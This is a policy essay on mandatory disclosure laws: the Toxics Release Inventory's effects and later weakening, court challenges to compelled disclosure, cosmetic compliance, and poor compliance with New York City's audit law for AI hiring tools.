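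In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, Cohen (2001), who had worked on the 1997 study, was sure that the TRI had changed what companies did but thought that nobody fully understood how. Share prices also fall after oil spills and prosecutions, and several studies had found that these falls only matched the fines and clean-up costs that investors expected, with no further loss that could be attributed to a damaged reputation. Cohen added that financial analysts had little use for environmental disclosures, partly because the format did not suit them.

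### Did neighbours?

The law's supporters had expected residents to act on the figures. Bui and Mayer tested this using house prices in Massachusetts between 1987 and 1992. If residents cared about the new information, prices should have fallen near plants that turned out to release a lot, and risen again as releases came down. Bui and Mayer tracked repeat sales of the same homes so they would not mistake differences between neighbourhoods for effects of pollution.

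The study found no significant effect on house prices when the figures first came out, or when releases later fell. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.5 per cent, even after a large reduction in releases. The result was the same in towns where many people read newspapers, so a lack of publicity does not seem to explain it. Reductions were also no larger in areas where residents were better able to organise against a polluter.

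Neighbours may already have known that the plant was dirty. House prices also reflect what buyers will pay, so a campaign by existing residents could succeed without changing them. Cohen cites a comparison of states that found larger reductions where more people belonged to environmental groups. That fits the idea that campaigners matter, but those states may also regulate more strictly.

Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, later challenged the finding that households ignore the TRI, reporting that additional TRI data led them to revise their beliefs about local pollution. New information may therefore have mattered more when it covered plants that people had not thought about. Even so, a fall in house prices gives a factory no direct reason to pollute less. Bui and Mayer note that the factory may even benefit, because land for expansion becomes cheaper.

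### Other laws and other causes

Plants had many reasons other than publicity to cut releases in the 1990s. Congress tightened air pollution law in 1990, and EPA persuaded companies to join its voluntary 33/50 programme. In Massachusetts, the 1989 Toxics Use Reduction Act added to what plants had to report. EPA's *Trends in Releases* acknowledges that releases also change with a plant's output, its raw materials and the equipment it installs. The Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2006 TRI Data* criticised EPA for not explaining a 24 per cent fall over five years. The public could not tell how much of the fall came from cleaner methods and how much from lower production or fewer reports.

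Bui tried to separate these causes for petroleum refineries, which had reported some of the largest reductions. Refineries suited the purpose because they all use similar, well-understood technology and cannot easily replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones. She linked each refinery's TRI reports to confidential census data on what it produced and what it spent on pollution control.

The refineries really had become cleaner. They were releasing less for a given amount of production, and not because they had changed their inputs or products. But their toxic air releases closely tracked their emissions of ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide and soot, which the law already limited. Toxic releases fell when refineries spent more on controlling these pollutants, and strict local air rules also affected toxic releases. Much of the toxic reduction was therefore a by-product of conventional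 regulation. For instance, equipment that stops petrol vapour from escaping also stops the benzene in it.

Bui concluded that people had overrated the TRI and underrated ordinary air regulation, but she left open the possibility that the TRI had helped. Refineries had significantly lower toxic emissions relative to their output in states with the strictest additional rules on toxics, such as statewide reduction goals. She therefore thought that if the TRI had reduced pollution, it was most likely because state and local officials used its figures to regulate.

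The effect of disclosure is hard to separate from that of other laws, because disclosure can lead to them. If a state sets a reduction goal because the TRI has shown how much its factories release, any resulting reduction is due partly to the figures and partly to the goal. The same is true of the 33/50 programme and, to some extent, the 1990 air pollution law, both of which drew on TRI figures. A study will therefore understate what the TRI achieved if it subtracts the effect of all other regulation, and overstate it if it ignores that regulation.

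Recent reductions have less to do with publicity. Air releases fell by 245 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, and electric utilities accounted for 138 million of that. Among power stations, only those that burn coal or oil have to report, so when a utility replaces coal with gas, wind or solar power, the TRI total falls whatever its reason for switching.

### Cleaner tests

Drinking water allows a better test of disclosure than toxic releases do. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report listing the contaminants they had found and any violations of the legal limits. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every customer. Smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a local newspaper.

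Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this cut-off to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers had been testing their water for years before the reports began, so records of violations covered the years before and after the policy. Bennear and Olmstead could therefore compare the change in violations at suppliers that had to mail reports with the change at those that did not. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as better treatment technology, would not bias the comparison.

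Having to mail their reports led the larger suppliers to reduce their violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more serious violations affecting health by 40 to 57 per cent. Most customers cannot switch to another water company, so the suppliers were probably responding to actual or expected complaints and political pressure.

The study has some weaknesses. Large suppliers differ from small ones in ways that may have changed over the same years, and the evidence comes from a single state. The reports also had an advantage over the TRI because they showed customers whether their supplier had broken a legal limit.

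*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* examines a British law that required publicly listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in a standard form. It compares changes in emissions at companies the law covered with those at companies it did not. The covered companies cut their emissions, and pressure from large investors, rival companies and others seems to have played a part. Companies that disclosed high emissions for their industry also had lower stock returns than expected, which fits Hamilton's original finding better than Bui's.

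Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied which plants improved most after the EPA expanded the TRI's chemical list and required them to disclose more. Plants close to their company's headquarters improved faster than others, and plants owned by private companies improved more than those owned by publicly traded companies. If companies acted mainly in response to falling share prices, the plants owned by publicly traded companies should have improved more.

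### How much credit publication deserves

American factories almost certainly release much less toxic waste than they did in 1988, though probably not 65 per cent less. If Bennear's highest estimate for Massachusetts held for the whole country, the real fall by 2008 would have been about 39 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because it leaves out changes in accounting and no one has made the same calculation nationally. The fall in harm to health is even less certain, because it depends on which chemicals declined and who was exposed to them.

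Publication caused some of the reduction, but nobody has established how much. Monsanto's pledge shows that at least one large company acted before the public had read the figures, and the drinking-water and carbon studies, which had proper comparisons, show that disclosure can reduce a hazard. Udall's "simply" is not justified, because the early figures coincided with new air rules, state programmes and a voluntary scheme run by the regulator, and the best study of a single industry attributes much of the improvement to conventional regulation.

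There is little sign that home buyers used the figures, and the evidence on investors is mixed. The evidence that officials used them is stronger, because toxic emissions were lower in states that had set their own goals. Cohen warned against assuming that another disclosure law would repeat the TRI's success when nobody knew quite why the TRI had worked.

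## How are disclosure duties weakened after they are enacted?

In October 2005 EPA proposed letting more plants file a short Toxics Release Inventory form without figures, and it notified Congress that it might stop collecting the reports every year. Both changes would have made it harder to compare a plant's figures from one year to the next, and neither required Congress to change the law. Security restrictions, exemptions, postponed deadlines and lawsuits have weakened other disclosure duties.

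### The short form

Since the 1995 reports, some plants have been able to file a two-page Form A for a chemical instead of the detailed Form R. Form A identifies the plant and the chemical but omits how many pounds went into the air, water and land, how much waste the plant recycled, burned or treated, and where it sent the rest. The plant certifies only that its total waste of all kinds for the year was below a limit, originally 500 pounds.

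EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) raised the ceiling for using Form A, the short form, to 5,000 pounds, of which up to 2,000 could be releases. It also let plants use Form A for lead, mercury and other chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in body tissue, but only if they released none of the chemical and recycled, burned or treated no more than 500 pounds of it. Plants still had to report dioxins on the long form.

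EPA treats a Form A as a range and enters the midpoint in its database. Under the new rule, that midpoint was 1,000 pounds for most chemicals, so the database would have shown no change if a plant's benzene emissions rose from 100 pounds to 1,900 or fell by the same amount.

EPA argued that the public would lose very little, because even if every eligible plant switched to Form A, the detailed reports would still cover all but 0.14 per cent of the pounds released nationally. EPA also expected the rule to encourage recycling, because it allowed more recycling than release.

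*Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted reports rather than pounds of chemicals. It found that plants could replace about 22,200 detailed reports, 28 per cent of the total, with less detailed ones, and that 3,565 plants would no longer have to give any figures. One of these plants, a petroleum terminal in Los Angeles County, had reported releasing 13 chemicals into the air, including benzene, in amounts below 2,000 pounds each.

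Both calculations can be right because a few very large sources account for most of the pounds released. The 1986 Act lets EPA change the thresholds only if plants still report a substantial majority of each chemical's total releases. That test keeps most of the national total reported, but it does little to ensure that people who live near a small source can find out what it releases.

GAO acknowledged that its figure was a maximum. Under the old rule, plants had used Form A for only 54 per cent of the reports that seemed to qualify. At that rate, they would have replaced about 12,000 detailed reports with Form A under the new rule.

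### Where the rule came from

EPA staff had considered raising the ceiling for most chemicals but dropped the idea because too much data would be lost. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve the forms that federal agencies use, wanted the ceiling raised tenfold. In June 2005 EPA's offices approved a draft rule without the tenfold increase, but senior managers later added it. Staff finished the economic analysis just before the head of EPA signed the proposal. He had promised OMB that EPA would reduce paperwork by the end of 2006.

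OMB had also raised the official estimate of how long the forms took, which would make the rule appear to save more time. EPA estimated that a plant that had filed before needed 14.5 hours to complete a Form R. OMB changed this to 25.2 hours for most chemicals, based on a 1998 survey of 18 respondents. EPA replied that all the data collected since 1998 gave an average of 12.5 hours, and an EPA memorandum recorded that "OMB did not like this result."

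EPA estimated the saving at about $6 million a year. GAO thought this was too high because a newer engineering study implied a saving about a quarter smaller. GAO testified to Congress that the average saving was less than $900 per plant.

### The states and Congress respond

EPA received well over 100,000 comments on its proposal, many of them from mass mailings. Only about 30 commenters supported it. Twelve state attorneys general wrote jointly that the changes would impair the efforts of governments, workers and firefighters to protect people from toxic releases. EPA then made two concessions. It added the 2,000-pound limit on releases, which its proposal had lacked, and dropped the idea of less frequent reports.

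The state officials who handled TRI data were less united. GAO surveyed them in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and 23 expected the new ceiling to harm the community's right to know, 11 expected no effect and 4 expected an improvement. The rest were uncertain or did not answer.

Twelve states sued the EPA on 28 November 2007. The California Attorney General's *Brown Sues EPA For Subverting Toxic Disclosure Rules* (2007) accused the agency of letting companies hide information about toxic chemicals at thousands of plants. Congress ended the dispute in March 2009 with a clause in a large spending act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* (2009), Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had helped negotiate the original disclosure rules in 1986, wrote the clause.

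The old ceiling applied again from the reports for 2008, so the looser 2006 rule covered two years of data. EPA (2009) estimated that restoring the ceiling would cost industry $7.36 million a year, or about $540 for each detailed report. It also calculated that with full use of the 2006 rule, nearly half of the postcodes with detailed reports would have lost some of them, and 557 would have lost them all.

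The spending act restored the old text only "until any future action taken by the Administrator", so EPA could change it again. Earlier bills in Congress would have written the 500-pound ceiling into the Act itself, where the agency could not have changed it.

### Reading rooms

Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must give EPA a risk management plan, and the first plans were due in June 1999. Each plan includes accident scenarios, which estimate how far a toxic cloud or an explosion would reach and how many people live within that distance. EPA intended to put the plans online, but the FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable collection of scenarios would help terrorists find the plants where an attack would kill the most people.

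Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) restricted access to the scenarios and released retailers of propane and similar fuels from the duty to file plans for those fuels. The government then set up 55 reading rooms around the country. According to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors must show official photo identification and sign in, and they may take notes but not copy anything. They may see the scenarios of up to ten plants a month, plus those of any plant that could affect the area where they live or work. Some rooms require an appointment several days ahead so that staff can have the papers printed and delivered. Minnesota, Oregon and Virginia have no reading room.

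These rules still let a resident find out about the plant down the road, but they make comparing plants almost impossible. At ten plants a month, one person would need a hundred years to read the scenarios of the nearly 12,000 plants in the programme.

After the attacks of September 2001, EPA also took the less sensitive parts of the plans off its website. Other agencies withdrew information too. The Department of Transportation restricted its pipeline maps, and the government asked libraries to destroy a disc of data on public water supplies. The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) credits volunteers with keeping much of the accident data public through a website called RTK.net. The Houston Chronicle later rescued that database, but nobody has updated it since April 2018.

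The security argument is strongest for the scenarios, because they estimate how many people each plant puts in danger. Dudley extended it to the TRI in 2004, arguing that the inventory might also help terrorists plan a chemical attack. That case is weaker because the TRI mostly shows what escaped in small amounts over a whole year, although Form R also gives the largest quantity on site, as a range. Both arguments leave out the protection that publicity can provide, since a plant has more reason to store less of a dangerous gas when its neighbours are watching.

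### An exemption for farms

Manure on large livestock farms gives off ammonia and hydrogen sulphide. Two federal laws require anyone who releases more than 100 pounds of either gas in a day to notify the authorities. The 1980 Superfund law on hazardous waste requires notice to a national response centre, and the 1986 right-to-know Act requires notice to state and local emergency planners.

In December 2008 EPA exempted all farms from the first duty for air emissions from animal waste, and all but the largest farms from the second. It reasoned that the notices were useless because no emergency crew would respond to one. The environmental group Waterkeeper Alliance sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the exemption, holding that the laws did not let EPA waive reports simply because it saw no use for them. The court also noted that the gases can reach toxic levels when workers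 stir a manure pit before pumping it out.

The ruling never took effect. In March 2018 Congress exempted farms from the Superfund duty, and in 2019 EPA removed the matching duty under the right-to-know Act. Congress made the 2018 exemption through a large spending act, as it had done in 2009 to restore the TRI reports. Congress has to pass such acts, so a short clause in one can strengthen or remove a disclosure duty without a separate vote.

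### EPA's changes of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 EPA proposed to end most of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, under which more than 8,000 facilities report their emissions every year. Some oil and gas operations would stay in the programme but would not have to report until 2034. More than a year later EPA had not finalised the proposal, so the duty remained law, but the agency had twice postponed the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions. They were originally due on 31 March 2026. EPA moved the deadline to 30 October and then, on 14 October, to 10 March 2027.

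According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), EPA said it delayed reporting a second time because it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments and could not get its online reporting system ready by October. It did not invite comments before making this change, and two environmental groups sued eight days later. Reports for 2026 are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025. An agency can thus interrupt disclosure for a year without repealing anything.

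States have filled part of the gap. New York adopted its own reporting programme, partly to protect against the federal cuts. But some state rules depend on the federal one. New Jersey's rules for gas utilities refer to EPA's measurement methods without specifying a version, so the rules could become obsolete if EPA abolishes the methods. California's rules cite dated versions and would still work, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026).

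EPA moved faster with the chemical accident plans. In March 2024 it put a search tool online for looking up the plants in the programme, the hazardous substances they handled and their safety records. The 1999 restrictions on accident scenarios stayed in place. The agency took the tool down late on a Friday in April 2025, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark*. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*.

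The tool was still offline in July 2026. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* directs the public to the reading rooms, to freedom of information requests and to a system that indicates whether an accident could affect a given address. Plants still file their plans under the same duty as before, but people outside government can no longer read them as easily.

A separate duty on the plants themselves has been tightened or loosened under each new president. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) describes how EPA adopted rules in 2017 that would have made more accident information public, cancelled many of them in 2019 before the main ones took effect, and brought many back in 2024 with a deadline of May 2027. In February 2026, EPA proposed to loosen them again, so a company that had put off preparing in 2017 would have lost nothing by waiting.

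The record on PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that can remain in the body for long periods, is mixed. A defence act for the 2020 budget year created two duties. For one, the act added more than 150 PFAS to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) and required EPA to add others once certain conditions are met, such as the agency finishing its assessment of a chemical's toxicity. EPA has complied, adding seven in 2024, nine in 2025 and another in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory* (2026).

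The other duty requires companies to report once on the PFAS they have made or imported since 2011, but the act left the details to EPA. The agency repeatedly postponed the start of reporting, and in November 2025 it proposed to exempt imported finished goods, by-products, impurities and mixtures containing 0.1 per cent PFAS or less. Both duties come from the same act, and the one that left EPA less discretion has held up better. EPA still has some control over that duty, because a chemical may never reach the list if the agency never finishes assessing it.

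### Challenges in court

Companies can also challenge a disclosure duty under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The result often depends on how strict a test the judges apply.

The mildest test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe him no fees if they lost their case, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could make him say so, because a business has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services. Such a requirement stands if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some courts have since accepted public purposes other than preventing deception.

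If *Zauderer* does not apply, the rule is harder to defend in court. For commercial speech, the government usually has to show that the rule directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. When the government dictates the content of noncommercial speech, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws pass because it requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

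The conflict-minerals case shows how much the choice of test matters. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigate whether certain metals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the SEC's rule, a company that could not rule this out might have to describe its products as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the requirement to make that statement in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in 2015.

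In the 2015 decision, two of the three judges held that *Zauderer* covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale. They also found the phrase controversial because it made a company accept moral blame for a war. The dissenting judge thought the phrase had a clear legal definition and that companies routinely have to tell investors facts about their products. After the ruling, companies still had to investigate their supply chains and file reports. In 2017, however, SEC staff announced they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that omitted the more detailed report on their investigation.

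A 2022 California law required large social media platforms to publish their terms of service and to report to the state twice a year on how, if at all, they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the reports on these categories in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. In September 2024 an appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies give their views on disputed political questions, and that this part of the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. California agreed in a settlement not to enforce that part.

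A TRI report of pounds of solvent is about as factual as a disclosure can be, but it is neither an advertisement nor a label, so on the conflict-minerals court's reading it would not qualify for *Zauderer*'s lenient test. The government would have to defend it under a stricter test, with evidence that publication works. A duty to describe how a company judges a contested subject is even more vulnerable to challenge. This matters for laws that ask AI developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk.

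### The case for trimming

Some cuts are justified. EPA found that about 2,700 reports on persistent chemicals would qualify for the short form (Form A) under its 2005 proposal, and that about 2,100 of these listed only zeros for releases, recycling and treatment. Many of the others concerned small amounts of lead. In 2001 EPA had lowered the reporting threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, which brought in many plants that handled little of it. Neighbours could still have learned from the short form that a plant used the chemical. EPA's offices had accepted this part of the rule because the public would lose no figures on releases.

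The saving was modest, though, because a plant has to determine that its releases are zero before it can claim the short form, and doing so is much of the work. One commenter made this point about the 77 per cent of eligible plants that had nothing to report.

Dudley argues more broadly that information costs money to produce and that more of it is not always better. A government should therefore compare the value of each new reporting requirement with its cost, which she thought EPA had not done when it expanded the TRI. The same standard applies to cuts, and GAO criticised EPA's analysis of the 2006 rule for not estimating the value of the information the public would lose.

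The farm exemption and the PFAS proposal also rest on reasonable complaints. A notice that no official will act on fails the fourth test of a working disclosure duty, but the court in the farm case found dangers that officials could act on. An importer of finished goods may have no practical way to learn what chemicals its suppliers used a decade ago, but the PFAS proposal's exemption for all imported goods would also cover importers who already know what is in them.

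EPA has found better ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Its free software takes a plant through a series of questions, does the threshold calculations and checks the form for mistakes. The agency estimated that this cut the time spent on certain reporting tasks by 15 per cent. GAO estimated that the annual saving was about twice that of the 2006 rule, and the public lost no data. In 2005 EPA also removed redundant and rarely used boxes from the forms. Anyone who proposes to reduce a disclosure duty should have to explain why measures like these are not enough.

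### Who defends the data

Fung and colleagues offer a political explanation for these cuts. Reporting costs fall on a limited number of companies with trade associations and lawyers, while the benefits are spread across residents, researchers and officials, most of whom will never notice that a particular figure has disappeared. Companies therefore have a stronger reason than the people who benefit to keep lobbying after the accident or scandal that led to the law has faded from the news.

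The history of the 2006 rule partly fits. SEJ's *States Sue EPA Over Data on Plants' Toxic Threat to Communities* (2007) reports that OMB dictated many of the changes at the urging of business lobbyists. But a plant manager had little reason to campaign for a saving of less than $900 a year. The National Mining Association, whose members reported the largest releases, told EPA that the proposal would give metal and coal mines little or no benefit. OMB's desire for a large, visible cut in paperwork seems to have mattered at least as much as any company's costs.

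Users who objected to the rule outnumbered its supporters by thousands to one in the comments, but it was adopted anyway. They won in 2009 partly because the attorneys general among them could sue and Lautenberg could write a clause into a spending bill. The administration that had adopted the rule had also left office by then. Neighbours of livestock farms won in court but had no comparable ally in Congress, and their victory lasted less than a year.

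Unusually, many of the companies that have to file greenhouse gas reports want to keep at least part of the requirement. They told EPA that the figures help them comply with foreign governments' requirements and show that American goods have a low carbon intensity. Such companies are likely to defend only the parts they need. According to *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (Otchere, 2026), the oil and gas industry has tried to save the federal system while weakening its rules on reporting methane.

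## How does a disclosure duty become paperwork while it stays in force?

A disclosure duty can stop working without any repeal, exemption or lawsuit. Companies keep filing and the regulator keeps counting the filings, but the hazard remains the same. Researchers disagree about who is to blame. Some blame courts that mistake signs of compliance for compliance, or companies that comply only for appearance. Others blame auditors who check records instead of conduct, or readers who cannot use the disclosures.

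### Looking compliant

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination on grounds such as race and sex but did not clearly define discrimination, so US employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant. Many adopted measures that outsiders could see, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. The sociologist Lauren Edelman built a theory on the law's ambiguity in 1992, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts.

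Edelman (2016) describes in *Working Law* how professionals then advised employers on what the law demanded, and how the procedures they recommended spread. Managers came to treat the law as a branch of good management. When employees sued, employers cited these procedures in their defense, and judges began to accept them.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to infer from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little clout and when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much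 more likely to win when judges relied on the procedures uncritically. Employers with working grievance systems may also discriminate less, which could explain part of that advantage.

The theory extends easily to a law that requires companies to describe how they manage a risk. It predicts that, even if everyone acts in good faith, the companies' documents will grow more alike as lawyers and consultants settle on a format, and regulators will come to accept that format as compliance.

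*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) puts more emphasis on bad faith. Many US laws reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. The signs of such a programme are easy to copy, and after an offence a court can hardly tell whether the programme ever worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a programme that only looks effective, keep the profit and escape much of the penalty. Managers may also do this at the company's expense if they collect the gains from misconduct and bear few of the losses.

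Krawiec thinks most managers are sincere, but expects the law to make even them waste money. An honest company has to buy whatever compliance measures are standard in its industry, or face harsher treatment when an employee breaks the rules. By one estimate that Krawiec cites, US companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results or none. If Krawiec is right, careless companies will file documents that look as good as those of careful ones, and readers will learn nothing from how much a company files.

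Outside audits may not keep a disclosure duty from becoming paperwork. *The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, describes much auditing as a ritual. Auditors often cannot inspect the activity that worries the public, so they inspect the company's system for controlling it. This is a procedural audit, an outside check that the company followed the required process. The company responds by building systems that are easy to audit, and everyone can be reassured while knowing little more about the hazard.

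Power's later work is less pessimistic about auditing. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power 2024) answers criticisms of the book, including criticisms of its account of how these effects persist, with a model based on the trail of records that an audit requires. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power 2019) uses that model to argue that auditing is not inherently harmful and can add value. On this view, what an auditor has to look at matters a great deal.

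### Readers who give up

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure would usually fail even if every company filed in good faith. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that mandate disclosures. Across the United States, such rules cover transactions as different as mortgages and dog sales.

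Each disclosure rule works only if many steps succeed. Legislators have to choose the right facts and describe them clearly. Companies then have to interpret the rule, gather the data and deliver it. Finally, readers have to find the information, understand it and apply it to their own case. If a disclosure depends on eight steps, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, all eight will succeed only 43 per cent of the time. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the figure drops to 17 per cent.

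Disclosure usually fails because people don't read or use what they are given. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), repeats the book's count of 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Richard Posner, a federal judge, admitted that he had signed his own home-loan papers without reading them. Most people dislike complicated decisions and make them quickly, and every new disclosure competes with all the others for their attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think simpler forms help little because the decisions themselves are complicated, and their book concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

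### Who else might be reading

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85 per cent of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, but objects that they never say what would count as success. What Craswell calls static disclosures aim to help buyers choose among the products already on sale, while dynamic disclosures aim to make sellers improve those products. Evidence that shoppers misunderstand a label counts heavily against a static disclosure, but a dynamic one may still lead sellers to improve their products.

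Ginger Jin, who studies disclosure, makes a similar point in The Regulatory Review. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, posted ratings of kidney dialysis centres. Patient numbers did not change in response, yet death rates later fell at the centres with bad ratings. Some of that fall may have been due to chance, because a centre that scores badly in an unlucky year will tend to do better in the next. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, writes in *Defending Disclosure*, also in The Regulatory Review, that having to produce the information can prompt a company to review its own conduct.

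Letting companies choose whether to disclose doesn't seem to work any better. Starting in 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to post their hygiene grades. Jin reports that only 57.6 per cent of inspections led to a grade being posted online. Of the restaurants that didn't post one, 48 per cent had an A, so a diner who took a missing grade as a bad sign would have been wrong about half the time.

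Another reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that experts can read disclosures for everyone else. The New Republic's *Show Me the Money* describes "smart disclosure", in which institutions publish detailed data in a standard, machine-readable form and intermediaries turn it into something useful, often an app. Campaigners, reporters and state officials acted as intermediaries for the Toxics Release Inventory. This reply is a good one only if experts can collect and compare the filings.

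In The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that their book is about one party to a transaction informing the other, not about reporting "emissions to the EPA", where the government needs the information to regulate. Their thesis therefore doesn't cover reports to an agency, although the official who receives a report may have no more time to read than a borrower does.

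Bubb accepts much of their critique but rejects their presumption against disclosure, and uses restaurant grades to show why. In Los Angeles, the grades were associated with a 20 per cent fall in food-borne illness. A later study found no health benefit in San Diego or New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its score at later inspections. Diners were much the same in all three cities, so the difference probably came from the quality of the inspections behind the grades.

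### Not filed: audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. Every year, they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool, but the law does not ban biased tools.

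The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may lead to an investigation.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Even among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, the students found only 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample leans towards professional jobs because it came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect.

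Those figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, and outsiders cannot see how much weight each gives the output. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell which explanation is true. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

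The published audits were suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

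Declining to post an audit can make financial sense for an employer. The fine runs from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a posted audit with a low ratio would be evidence for the plaintiff. This is close to the behaviour Krawiec predicts, except that here the employers with something to hide gain most by posting nothing.

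Applicants got little from the audits either. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Expert readers were hardly better off, because the city keeps no central collection of audits, and assembling even a few took the work of a class of students.

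According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave many details of the audit to the auditor or to standard-setting bodies, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do require employers to disclose any historical data they exclude.

The city depends on complaints to enforce the law, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints by 2024. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found one possible reason. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff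 found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Filed but uninformative: slavery and conflict minerals

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires businesses with an annual turnover of £36 million or more to publish a yearly statement of the steps they have taken to keep slavery and trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. The Act lists six subjects that the statement may cover, such as policies, staff training and risk assessment, but requires none of them. A company can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

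A director has to sign the statement, and the company must link to it from its home page. The main sanction is a court order to publish, which the government did not seek in the Act's first years. An independent review estimated in 2019 that about 40 per cent of eligible companies were not complying at all, so the duty often fails the first test as well as the second.

A company that publishes a statement can satisfy the Act with a paragraph condemning slavery, another on its supplier code and a third on training, even if it has never visited a supplier. A company that inspected every factory and found forced labour in two of them might well publish a statement that looks worse. Edelman's theory implies that statements will converge in this setting, because the law leaves their content open and readers cannot observe the conduct behind them.

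British companies also have to publish a free-form account of their tax strategy, which outsiders find hard to process too. *The Effect of Intermediary Coverage on Disclosure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) describes an experiment in which a researcher and a campaign group randomly chose which companies' tax statements would receive attention from the group and the press. In theory, coverage by expert readers may embarrass companies into publishing more, but it may also lead them to publish less because it makes the information easier to use against them.

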